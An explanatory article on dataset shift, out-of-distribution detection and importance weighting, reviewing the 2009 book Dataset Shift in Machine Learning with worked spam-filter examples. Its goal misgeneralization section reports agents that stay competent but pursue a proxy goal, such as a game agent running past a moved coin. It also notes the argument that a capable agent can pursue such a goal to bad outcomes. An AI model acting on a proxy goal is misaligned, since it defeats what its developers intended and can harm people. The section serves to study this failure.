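# Textbooks and surveys teaching dataset shift and out-of-distribution detection

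## What do dataset shift, out-of-distribution detection and goal misgeneralization mean?

Dataset shift, also called distribution shift, is any difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues opened *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), the first book-length collection on the subject, with the example of engineers who spend a few years building an email filter and find on its release that the spam has changed. Textbooks, surveys and university courses have taught the subject since.

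Two newer subjects are closely related to dataset shift. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding, while a model is running, whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. The name dates from 2017, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Goal misgeneralization, a term from AI safety research, is when a model stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

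### The assumption behind a test score

Most of this literature concerns supervised learning, in which a model learns from pairs of an input x, such as an email, and the correct output y, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. Practitioners usually assume that their data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every pair, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same p(x, y). Dataset shift violates the "identically distributed" part of this assumption, which Wong (2022) writes as p_train = p_test in *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania.

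The equation matters because of what a test score estimates. Let L(f(x), y) be the loss, a number for how bad the model's prediction f(x) is when the truth is y. A developer would like to know the risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from p(x, y).

Nobody has the whole distribution, so the developer averages the loss over n examples kept out of training:

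(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a general textbook, explains that the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the average converges on the risk under whichever distribution supplied the examples. Suppose a filter sorts 82% of 10,000 held-out emails correctly. The standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the test precisely measures accuracy on that kind of email. If users receive a different kind, a larger test set of the original kind only narrows the interval around a figure that is wrong for their email.

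The source distribution is the one a model learns from, and the target distribution is the one it works on. The word "test" is ambiguous because some authors use it for held-out source data and others for target data.

*Dive into Deep Learning* argues that no method can cope with every possible target distribution. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs, and in the target data the images stay the same but every label flips, so that cats count as dogs and dogs as cats. A developer with labelled source data and unlabelled target images could not distinguish this case from one in which nothing had changed. Learning under shift therefore requires an assumption about how source and target are related. The standard types of shift are such assumptions, and each holds one part of the distribution fixed while letting another change.

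### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

Here, p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the rule linking inputs to outputs. The term p(y) is how often each output occurs, and p(x|y) describes what the inputs look like for a given output.

- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable.)
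- **Label shift,** or prior probability shift: p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same.
- **Concept shift:** the rule p(y|x) itself changes.

Suppose a spam filter's only input is the length of each email. In the training data, 20% of emails are long. Half of the long emails and 10% of the short ones are spam, so 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18% of all emails are spam.

Now suppose the share of long emails rises to 60%, while 50% of long emails and 10% of short emails are still spam. This is covariate shift. Spam rises to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% of all email because more emails are long.

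In an example of concept shift, the share of long emails could stay at 20% while only 10% of them are spam. Length would then no longer help predict whether an email is spam, and the overall share of spam would fall to 10%.

Label shift takes one more step. In the training data 56% of spam is long (0.10 out of 0.18), against 12% of legitimate email (0.10 out of 0.82). Hold those two figures fixed and let spammers send more of the same until half of all email is spam. By Bayes' rule the share of spam among long emails is then

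0.5 × 0.56 / (0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 82%.

| | Training | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long emails, share of all | 20% | 60% | 20% | 34% |
| Spam among long emails | 50% | 50% | 10% | 82% |
| Spam among short emails | 10% | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Spam overall | 18% | 34% | 10% | 50% |
| Long emails among spam | 56% | 88% | 20% | 56% |
| Accuracy of a filter that flags every long email | 82% | 66% | 74% | 72% |
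| Accuracy of a filter that flags nothing | 82% | 66% | 90% | 50% |

The last two rows compare two crude filters, one that flags every long email and one that flags nothing. Exactly half of the long emails in training are spam, so both filters score 82% there, and a developer couldn't choose between them from the training score alone. The filter that flags nothing does better under concept shift, while the one that flags long emails does better by 22 points under label shift.

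In the table, label shift also changes p(y|x), from 50% to 82% for long emails. It is not a concept shift because p(x|y) stays the same, and p(y|x) changes only because spam has become more common. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out which quantities change under each type of shift, and concept shift changes both conditionals. In the example, concept shift lowers the share of spam that is long from 56% to 20%.

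Which assumption suits a problem depends largely on whether the input causes the output or the output causes the input. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tie covariate shift to problems where the input determines the output, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They tie label shift to problems where the output produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. During an epidemic, for example, the disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Real data can change in several ways at once. When p(x) and p(y|x) both change without restriction, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve.

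### Conflicting names

Authors do not agree on what these terms mean. In a 2012 review of published definitions, Moreno-Torres and colleagues found "concept shift" and "concept drift" used both for every kind of dataset shift and for a change in p(y|x) alone. One definition of covariate shift required p(y|x) to change, although the term usually means that p(y|x) stays the same. Nitesh Chawla co-wrote both that definition and the review that set it aside. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called the inconsistency "a disservice to the field", partly because it makes the literature hard to search.

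Despite their proposals, texts still use the terms differently. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "concept shift" to include the appearance of classes absent from training, such as when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown a fox. Yang and colleagues call this "semantic (label) shift". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the standard formula for label shift but illustrates it with a new class. Wong gives a "contrived" example of label shift in which experts discover that an animal they had been calling a cat is a dog. By the definitions in the same notes, this looks more like concept shift.

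The meaning of "domain shift" varies even more. In the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume, Amos Storkey lists more shifts than the three above and uses "domain shift" only for changes in measurement, such as a switch of units. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) treats it as another name for covariate shift, and Wong treats it as one type of covariate shift.

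In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. The agent's actions help determine which inputs it receives next, so its data can shift even when the environment stays the same. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers in this field still compare different things under one name: sequences of actions, the situations an agent visits, or the datasets it learned from.

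Below, the three types have the meanings given in the spam filter example, and a new class is called a "new class". The data-stream literature uses "concept drift" for change in the joint distribution over time, and calls the drift "real" when p(y|x) changes and "virtual" when only p(x) does. "Domain shift" appears only with its author's definition.

### Adapting, generalizing and detecting

People who expect a shift can do three things about it. They can adapt the model to a particular target distribution, using data from that distribution. They can try to build a model in advance that generalizes well to distributions it was not trained on. Or they can detect the shift, so they know when not to rely on the model.

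Tamang and colleagues distinguish the methods by their access to target data: transfer learning uses labelled examples, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalization has none.

One can detect shift in a batch of target data by comparing its inputs with the training inputs. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) points out that, for a single case, practitioners have to rely on anomaly detection or on a model whose outputs reflect its uncertainty. OOD detection is the kind used on single cases.

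In the spam filter example, someone could detect the covariate shift from a week's email, because 60% of it is long instead of 20%. They couldn't detect it from a single email, because long emails were common enough in training. Under the concept shift, the distribution of lengths is exactly the same as before, so they could detect the change only with new labels. The label shift raises the share of long emails to 34%, but a covariate shift could do the same, and someone without labels can't tell which has occurred. The difference matters because 82% of long emails would be spam under the label shift, but only 50% under the covariate shift.

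OOD detection is easier when inputs fall outside the support of the source, the set of inputs to which the source distribution gives nonzero probability. Suppose emails start arriving that contain a picture and no text, and the training data had no such emails. The source distribution doesn't define p(y|x) for them, so it makes no sense to ask whether the rule for labeling them has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states more generally that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the source and target supports do not match.

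Generalizing and detecting can also conflict, because a model cannot both classify an unusual input and reject it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of document images, describes a separate test set for each task. A classifier should label the 1,002 documents in the first set, which belong to the known categories but come from a different distribution. It should reject the documents in the second set, which belong to no known category.

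Telling familiar documents from foreign ones is harder than it sounds. Other researchers treated receipts and business cards as foreign to the collection, but its "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. A detector that correctly accepted a receipt as familiar would have been marked wrong. The researchers could hardly have known this, because the collection's creators never published definitions of the categories.

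Most work on OOD detection focuses on detecting new classes, and treats recognizing known classes that look different from the training data as a generalization problem. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as in medical imaging, where a developer may want the model to reject anything that differs from its training data, even if the input belongs to a known class.

### Goal misgeneralization

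The failures described so far are labels that were wrong or should not have been given. A system that acts can also fail through goal misgeneralization, in which it stays competent on new inputs but pursues an unintended goal, even though the feedback in its training was correct. The unintended goal is called a proxy goal, and it coincided with the intended goal in training but differed from it later. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). An agent was rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of each level of a video game. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

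The condition about correct feedback separates goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as giving a model a goal that is itself an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. The condition about competence separates it from capability misgeneralization, in which a model becomes incompetent on new inputs. "Goal" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, not that the model represents a goal internally or desires anything.

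Goal misgeneralization and dataset shift seem to describe the same event. Langosco and colleagues class goal misgeneralization as a failure of OOD generalization, which means performing well on inputs from a distribution other than the training one. Shah and colleagues explain that it arises when two versions of a model both score well in training but differ afterwards, and the training score does not determine which one a developer gets. This explanation also fits the two crude spam filters. If goal misgeneralization were nothing more than this, the remedies in the older literature should work for it too.

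*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a technique that normally helps generalization may do nothing to prevent goal misgeneralization, or may make it worse. Its example is an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the world model would make the agent less likely to blunder in new conditions, but if the reward estimate is biased, the same improvement would also make it better at reaching the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues add that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, whereas a capable one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, although either can score low on the target distribution.

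## What does the 2009 book Dataset Shift in Machine Learning teach?

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* grew out of a workshop at the 2006 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a major machine learning conference. Most contributors spoke at or attended the workshop. The opening chapter, Storkey's *When Training and Test Distributions are Different* (2007), is based on a talk whose recording has had about 7,000 views online.

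Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues edited the book for an MIT Press series based on workshops. Part I introduces the subject in two chapters. Part II has three chapters of theory, and Part III has five on algorithms for covariate shift. In Part IV, five contributors give their opinions without having seen one another's.

The book is mainly for researchers. Its editors describe it as an overview of recent efforts in the field, and the chapters after Part I read like research papers, with proofs and no exercises. Even the introduction assumes some background. Storkey illustrates it with Gaussian processes, which make predictions using a probability distribution over possible functions, and refers readers who don't know them to another book.

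### Storkey's six kinds of shift

Storkey begins by asking whether a camera company's pattern recognition software will work on other cameras, and whether one country's successful measure against underage drinking will work in another. The answers depend on how the original data were produced and which part of that process has changed. Storkey distinguishes six cases and draws a causal graph for each, with arrows from causes to effects.

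| Kind of shift | Causal graph | What changes | Storkey's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | x → y | How common each input is | A smoking ban changes the habits from which a model predicts lung cancer |
| Prior probability shift | y → x | How common each output is | The share of spam in email changes |
| Sample selection bias | x → y, and both → v | Some cases are less likely to enter the training data | A street survey misses people who have trouble walking |
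| Imbalanced data | y → v | The developer discards examples of common classes | A bank wants to predict rare loan defaults |
| Domain shift | x₀ → y and x₀ → x | How the measurement x reflects x₀ | Inflation changes what a sum of money is worth |
| Source component shift | s → x and y | The mix of sources | A retailer buys from several factories in varying proportions |

Here v records whether an example entered the training data, x₀ is an underlying quantity that nobody observes directly, and s is the source of an example.

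The direction of the arrows matters because most classifiers are conditional models, which estimate p(y|x) without modeling how the inputs arise. Such a model can be accurate even when y causes x, as long as the data distribution stays the same. For example, a filter that had correctly learned the share of spam among long emails would be wrong once spammers sent more of the same spam.

When x causes y, a correct model of p(y | x) stays correct if p(x) changes. For example, ignoring passive smoking, as Storkey does, one smoker's risk of lung cancer doesn't depend on other people's smoking habits, so a correct model of that risk still holds after a smoking ban.

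This holds only if the model can represent the true rule. In a later chapter of the book, Matthias Hein tested two classifiers on points in a checkerboard of four squares, where the class to predict was the colour of the square. Two neighbouring squares held 80% of the training points, while one of the other two held 70% of the test points. The rule linking position to colour never changed. Over 20 runs with 200 training points each, a flexible classifier's average error rose from 5.3% to 7.9%. The average error of a classifier that could only draw a straight line rose from 28.8% to 72.4%, far worse than guessing. A straight line can separate the two squares that held most of the training points while getting the other two wrong, which gives an error of 20% in training and 80% in the test. The book's contributors disagreed about whether to handle this by reweighting the training data or by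 choosing a better model.

Lars Kai Hansen adds in his chapter that when a model is too simple, covariate shift can look like a change in the true rule. For example, the straight line that best fits a curve depends on which part of the curve the data come from.

Storkey's graphs also suggest remedies. Under prior probability shift, a model of p(x|y) remains valid and only p(y) needs replacing. If nobody knows the new p(y), the target inputs provide evidence about it. In the spam example, 56% of spam and 12% of legitimate email is long. If 34% of the new email is long, the share of spam s must satisfy

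0.56s + 0.12(1 − s) = 0.34,

so s = 0.5. (Storkey's own method starts from a prior distribution over possible values of p(y) and updates it.) The answer is only as good as the assumption that this is the kind of shift that occurred.

Developers create a shift on purpose when they rebalance imbalanced data. Suppose 1% of borrowers default, and a bank trains a model on equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters. The model's odds of default will be 99 times too high. If it gives a borrower a 90% chance of default, or odds of 9 to 1, the correct odds are 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. Storkey notes that practitioners often skip this correction and find that the classifier seems to work better. His explanation is that they care more about catching the rare cases, and inflating the probabilities happens to have the same effect as treating a missed case as a worse error.

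Sample selection bias can mislead anyone who evaluates an intervention. Suppose health officials pick the regions with the highest rates of an illness, take measures there and see the rates fall. The rates would probably have fallen anyway, because the officials chose regions where chance had helped raise the figures.

Storkey thinks source component shift may be the most common kind of dataset shift. For instance, a university's network traffic varies over the year because different groups of students are present. Source component shift resembles sample selection bias, except that the change is in what produces the data rather than in how someone collects them.

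Storkey also warns that methods which allow for shift can do worse than ordinary ones when there is no shift. He considers it negligent to release a model without checking it in the environment where people will use it, and notes that even a few labelled examples from that environment are very informative. At the end of the chapter, he asks whether the problem is best posed with one labelled training set and one unlabelled test set, as it is in much of the book.

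### Corfield on which regularities carry over

Using Storkey's graphs requires knowing which one applies. Corfield argues in the book's second chapter, *Projection and Projectability*, that such judgements rest on background knowledge. Philosophers use "projection" to mean extending an observed regularity to new times and places. Corfield's main example is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", published in 1955.

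Suppose that every emerald anyone has observed before some time t is green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue". A thing first observed before t is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. All the emeralds observed so far are therefore grue as well as green. The same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these conflict about emeralds that people first observe after t. The first implies that they will be green and the second that they will be blue. (No emerald changes colour in either case.)

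The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but whether that makes it more complicated than "green" depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before t, and green otherwise. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first observed before t and bleen otherwise, so the definition of "green" would mention a time.

Goodman's solution was that people project "green" because colour words have a record of successful projections. Corfield thinks the choice depends on more than vocabulary. Nothing people know about minerals or optics suggests a connection between an emerald's colour and the date someone first saw it. Background knowledge can also count against projecting "green". For example, someone who sees only green leaves from May to July doesn't expect every leaf to be green in November.

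Corfield imagines that the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images of handwritten digits but in only 20% of the test images, and that its darkness made no difference to the classification in training. Most people would happily ignore the change because they know what digits look like, but they would be much less confident if they saw the same numbers with meaningless labels. Corfield adds that all learning involves covariate shift if time and place count as inputs, since people use a model later than they collected its training data.

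More observations from before t would not help anyone choose between "green" and "grue", because they would all fit both. Shah and colleagues' explanation of goal misgeneralization has the same structure, with two models that get the same training score.

Corfield offers less guidance on how to address the problem. He lists some assumptions that researchers had already built into algorithms, such as that a digit remains the same digit after a slight rotation. But he has no general method for finding the relevant knowledge, and hopes that algorithms will eventually learn it.

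### Is covariate shift an empty assumption?

In Part IV, the computer scientist Shai Ben-David makes a similar criticism of the book's main topic. He calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless it comes with a restriction on the possible labelling functions (the rules that might assign labels to inputs).

There are far more possible emails or images than any dataset contains, so the same input is unlikely to appear in both the training and the test data. If no input appears in both, the two datasets cannot show that the labelling rule has changed.

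Ben-David's example is a training set in which every label is 1 and a test set in which every label is 0. One fixed labelling function could produce both if the training distribution covered only inputs labelled 1 and the test distribution only inputs labelled 0. The covariate shift assumption would then hold, but nothing learned from the training data would apply to the test data.

Goodman's emeralds can be described in the same way. If the input includes the date of first observation, "green before t and blue afterwards" is a single fixed rule, and only the distribution of inputs changes at t.

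The standard methods for covariate shift also require the training distribution to cover every input that can occur in the target data. Ben-David's example doesn't meet this requirement, but nobody could tell that from data this sparse. The covariate shift assumption is easier to test when there are few possible inputs. The spam filter that looks only at length has two, so anyone with labelled email from before and after a change could check whether half of the long emails were still spam.

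Ben-David's remedy is to also assume, for instance, that a linear function approximates the labels well, so that the labels of some inputs constrain the labels of others. This assumption can be wrong too, as it was for the straight-line classifier on Hein's checkerboard.

### A game against an adversary

Most of the algorithms in Part III use unlabelled inputs from the target distribution. Amir Globerson and three co-authors instead train a classifier for the worst case, without any target data. They describe training as a game between a player who chooses the classifier and an adversary who can delete K features from each example, by setting them to zero, to do as much damage as possible. The adversary can choose different features for each example. In a spam filter, the features are words.

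Their starting point is the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier. A linear SVM gives each feature j a weight wⱼ and adds up the weighted features to get a score, w·x. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. Training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ),

where the first term keeps the weights small, the second penalizes margins below 1, and C sets the balance between them. Globerson and his co-authors subtract from each margin what the adversary can take away:

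½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ).

Here sᵢ is the sum of the K largest values of yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, the contributions of the features that most help classify example i correctly.

Suppose three words contribute 3, 1 and 0.5 to the margin of a spam email, for a total of 4.5. An adversary who can delete one word will delete the first and leave a margin of 1.5. If each word had contributed 1.5, the total would have been the same, but the deletion would have left a margin of 3. A classifier therefore does better in this game if it spreads its weight over many features. The number of possible deletions is enormous, but the whole problem is equivalent to a convex quadratic program, which existing methods can solve exactly and efficiently.

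They tested the method on a public spam filtering challenge, with 4,000 training emails from one inbox and 7,500 test emails from three others. The vocabulary had 206,908 words, and the method assumed an adversary who could delete 14 of them from each email. The resulting classifier labeled 86.63% of the test emails correctly, compared with 77.20% for a standard SVM, a difference of about 700 emails. Nobody had deleted words from the test emails, so the method helped with ordinary differences between people's inboxes rather than the deletions it was designed for.

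This was one comparison on one dataset, and the authors gave no error bars. They also had to choose K, which they did for the spam test with a separate tuning set. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they deleted pixels from the tuning images in the same way as from the test images. A developer who doesn't know what shift to expect can't match the tuning data to it like this, and the authors acknowledge that preparing for too strong an adversary can reduce accuracy. The game also doesn't include other things real spammers can do, such as adding innocent words or changing spellings.

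### The book in today's courses

There is some evidence that courses have used the book. The University of Pennsylvania's computer science course CIS 700 had the full text among its papers in 2019. Kellis's 2023 lecture *Dataset Shift*, in MIT's course on machine learning for healthcare, used parts of Storkey's chapter. Neither course seems to have used the book as its main text.

Kellis cites the book for "domain shift" and gives the example of hospitals switching from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10. The slides also reuse Storkey's diagram of a straight line that fits the training data as a whole but misses the region where the test data lie. Kellis explains the causes of covariate shift and label shift in much the same way as Storkey's chapter, then applies causal graphs to smaller changes, such as differences in which patients hospitals order lab tests for.

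The lecture also includes a reassuring theorem about covariate shift. If the training distribution covers the target, a learner with infinite training data can do as well on the target as any classifier could. The next slide reads, "We never have infinite data!" Ben-David made the same complaint about theories of this kind in 2009.

The taxonomy and causal explanations have lasted well, and a student today could get most of the book's value from Part I and the closing comments, about 45 pages. The algorithms are more dated. They are mainly for linear models and kernel methods such as SVMs, and the index has no entry for neural networks. A reader will not learn how deep networks, which learn their own features from data, respond to shift. The book also predates most of the current research covered in the MIT lecture, such as looking for features whose relation to the label stays the same across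 hospitals.

The book also doesn't treat OOD detection as a separate subject. Its index has one entry for "novelty detection", which points to a page in a chapter on reweighting. The classifiers described by Hein and by Globerson and his co-authors have to label every input, however unfamiliar.

The index also does not mention reinforcement learning. The book comes closest to sequential decisions in its chapters on active learning, where a learner chooses which inputs to have labeled. These choices make the training inputs differ from the target inputs, so the learner causes its own covariate shift. But the choices affect only what it learns. The book does not deal with agents whose actions change the situations they face, and the failures it measures are prediction errors.

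## Can reweighting the training data correct for covariate shift?

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which weights each training example according to how common its input is in the target data. Four of the five chapters on algorithms in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume use it, although some of the book's contributors doubted that it was necessary.

Before the term "covariate shift" existed, survey statisticians already gave extra weight to the kinds of people their sampling was likely to miss. Hidetoshi Shimodaira, the statistician who coined the term for the title of a 2000 paper, writes in the volume that weighting was not the paper's main contribution.

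### Why the weights work

A developer wants to know a model's risk on the target distribution but has labels only from the source. Summing over all pairs of input and output, the target risk is

R_target(f) = Σ p_target(x, y) L(f(x), y)

= Σ p_source(x, y) × [p_target(x, y) / p_source(x, y)] × L(f(x), y).

The second line only multiplies and divides by the same number. Each joint probability equals p(y|x) p(x), and under covariate shift p(y|x) is the same in both distributions, so it cancels. What remains in the brackets is the importance weight,

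w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

and therefore

R_target(f) = E_source[w(x) L(f(x), y)].

The target risk is the source risk with each example weighted by w(x). The weights depend only on inputs, so the developer needs no target labels.

In the spam example, covariate shift raised the share of long emails from 20% to 60%. Long emails get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and short ones 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A filter that flags nothing is wrong about every spam email, which means half of the long emails and 10% of the short ones. Its training error is

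0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18,

and its reweighted error is

0.2 × 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.34,

which is its true error on the target.

These weights are wrong for other kinds of shift. Under the label shift in the same example, 34% of emails were long and half of all email was spam. A developer who mistook this for covariate shift would use weights of about 1.7 for long emails and 0.8 for short ones, and would estimate the filter's error at 24% when it is 50%. The correct weights for label shift are ratios of output frequencies, p_target(y)/p_source(y).

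The formula also divides by p_source(x), so the source's support must contain the target's. If emails with a picture and no text appear only in the target, there are no such training examples to upweight, and a filter's error on them could be anything. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, warns that even when the condition holds, the weights become very large for inputs that were rare in training.

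### The price of weighting

Large weights make the results less precise. Suppose there are 100 training emails, 20 of them long. After weighting, those 20 supply 60% of the total weight, so a few unusual long emails can change the result considerably. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size here is 100² / (20 × 3² + 80 × 0.5²) = 10,000/200 = 50, so the 100 weighted emails give about as much precision as 50 equally weighted ones. This is a rule of thumb, because precision also depends on which emails the filter gets wrong. If only one of the 100 emails had been long, its weight would have been 60 and the effective sample size would have been less than 3.

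Kanamori and Shimodaira, in their chapter of the 2009 volume, show both the benefit and the cost of reweighting by fitting a straight line to a curve, y = x³ − x plus noise. The training inputs are centred on 0.5 and the target inputs on 0. With unlimited data, the best line has a slope of 0.5 for the training distribution and −0.73 for the target. A weighted line fitted to 100 training points was close to the line fitted directly to target data.

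They then compromised between full weighting and none by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. In the spam example, λ = 0.5 changes the weights from 3 and 0.5 to about 1.7 and 0.7, which raises the effective sample size from 50 to 83. But long emails then supply 38% of the total weight instead of 60%, so the estimate is biased towards the source. Kanamori and Shimodaira chose λ with a formula that estimates the target loss and includes a penalty for variance. For the 100 points on the curve, the formula gave λ = 0.56.

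### Estimating the weights

In practice, nobody knows the true weights. One could estimate the source and target densities separately and divide the target by the source, but small errors in the source density cause large errors in the weights wherever that density is low. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, recommend estimating the ratio directly, citing Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a harder problem as a step towards an easier one. The ratio should be easier to estimate than the densities because different pairs of densities can have the same ratio.

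Four well-known methods do this, using only unlabelled inputs from the source and the target.

Kernel mean matching describes each input x by a list of features Φ(x), which can be infinitely long because the method uses it only through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. It chooses weights that bring the average features of the n source inputs xᵢ as close as possible to those of the m target inputs x′ⱼ:

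minimize ‖(1/n) Σ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ)‖².

A cap on each weight stops single examples from dominating.

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) learns a weight function w(x). Multiplying the source density by the correct weights gives the target density, so KLIEP fits the weights that make the observed target inputs most probable. It maximizes the average of log w(x) over the target inputs while keeping the average of w(x) over the source inputs at 1.

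Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) minimizes the squared difference between w(x) and the true ratio, averaged over the source. The true ratio is unknown, but expanding the square leaves only one term that contains both it and w(x), and that term equals the average of w(x) over the target. The method therefore minimizes

½ E_source[w(x)²] − E_target[w(x)],

which it can estimate from the two samples. The solution requires only a set of linear equations, so it is fast to compute.

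The last method trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and outputs the probability r(x) that an input x came from the source, then r(x) = p_source(x) / (p_source(x) + p_target(x)). Rearranging gives w(x) = 1/r(x) − 1.

For the spam filter, each method only has to find two weights, a for long emails and b for short ones.

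| Method | Problem to solve |
|---|---|
| Kernel mean matching | Match the shares of long and short emails: 0.2a = 0.6 and 0.8b = 0.4 |
| KLIEP | Maximize 0.6 log a + 0.4 log b, with 0.2a + 0.8b = 1 |
| uLSIF | Minimize ½(0.2a² + 0.8b²) − (0.6a + 0.4b) |
| Classifier | Learn that 1/4 of long emails and 2/3 of short ones come from the source, so a = 4 − 1 and b = 1.5 − 1 |

All four give a = 3 and b = 0.5. They can give different answers on real data, where almost every input is unique and each method relies on an assumption about how the weights vary between similar inputs.

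The classifier's accuracy also gives an idea of how large the shift is. In this example, the best possible classifier would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the inputs had not shifted.

In their chapter of the volume, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer compared several ways of estimating weights for a spam filter. They trained on 1,000 emails from various sources and tested on nine people's inboxes. They scored each filter by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random spam email as more suspicious than a random legitimate one. The classifier-based methods and kernel mean matching all beat an unweighted filter, but estimating the two densities separately did not. With about 1,000 unlabelled emails from the user's inbox, their best method reduced the shortfall from a perfect AUC by 30%, but the absolute gain was tiny because the unweighted filter already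 had an average AUC of 0.994.

The ranking of methods also depended on the task. Kernel mean matching did far worse than no weighting when the training data were computer science papers from before 1996 and the test data were later papers. It was among the best methods when the training data came from one minefield and the test data from another, although the gains were only a few thousandths of AUC.

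Ben-David objects that no finite sample can give a reliable estimate of the ratio unless one restricts the possible distributions. Even when the number of possible inputs is finite, a reliable estimate takes a sample nearly as large as that number. That is easy to collect for a filter whose only input is "long" or "short", but a filter that checks whether each of 20 words is present has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs. The four methods need less data because they assume that the ratio has a simple form, so the accuracy of the weights depends on how well that assumption holds.

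### Two monographs

Masashi Sugiyama, one of the 2009 volume's editors, co-wrote two books that teach this material at greater length. *Machine learning in non-stationary environments* (Sugiyama and Kawanabe, 2012) deals only with covariate shift. It covers weighted training, choosing a model and estimating the weights, followed by applications, and has a separate part on active learning.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012) organize *Density Ratio Estimation in Machine Learning* around the density ratio. They give each family of estimators a chapter, then present a framework that unifies them. Correcting for shift is only one application, alongside comparing distributions and measuring how strongly variables depend on each other. Their shorter review, *Density Ratio Estimation*, also lists outlier detection and causal inference.

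Sugiyama and Kawanabe is the better starting point for someone with a shifted dataset. The other book is more useful for choosing an estimator or studying its theory. Both came out in early 2012, before deep networks became the standard method in machine learning, so neither is a guide to how weighting affects such networks.

### Is weighting necessary?

Storkey argues in the 2009 volume that weighting offers no fundamental modelling benefit, only the computational benefit of not having to model regions where nobody will need predictions. A correct model of p(y|x) stays correct under covariate shift, so giving some examples less weight only discards information. Weighting helps in Kanamori and Shimodaira's example because a straight line can't follow the whole curve, but a more flexible model could.

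Shimodaira agrees that one should ignore covariate shift if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true rule. But Shimodaira thinks such models are hard to find outside very simple applications. In molecular evolution, for instance, researchers kept making their models more complicated, but DNA data accumulated so quickly that the models' errors remained large relative to the amount of data. The University of Pennsylvania lecture likewise says that correct specification "rarely holds in practice". Even so, Shimodaira had moved on to other research, partly for lack of a good application for covariate shift.

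Sugiyama argues that weighting is still necessary even if developers can use a sufficiently complex model. A model that is too complex has high variance, so developers have to compare models of different complexity, usually with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing. Some of these models will be too simple, and under covariate shift, unweighted cross-validation gives a biased estimate of their error on the target data.

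Suppose a simple filter misclassifies 5% of short emails and 40% of long ones, while a complex filter misclassifies 10% and 25%. On the source data, where 20% of emails are long, the simple filter has the lower error, 12% against 13%. On the target data, where 60% are long, the complex filter has the lower error, 19% against 26%. Given enough data, weighted cross-validation would favour the complex filter. A developer could accept Storkey's argument about training and still need weights to choose a model.

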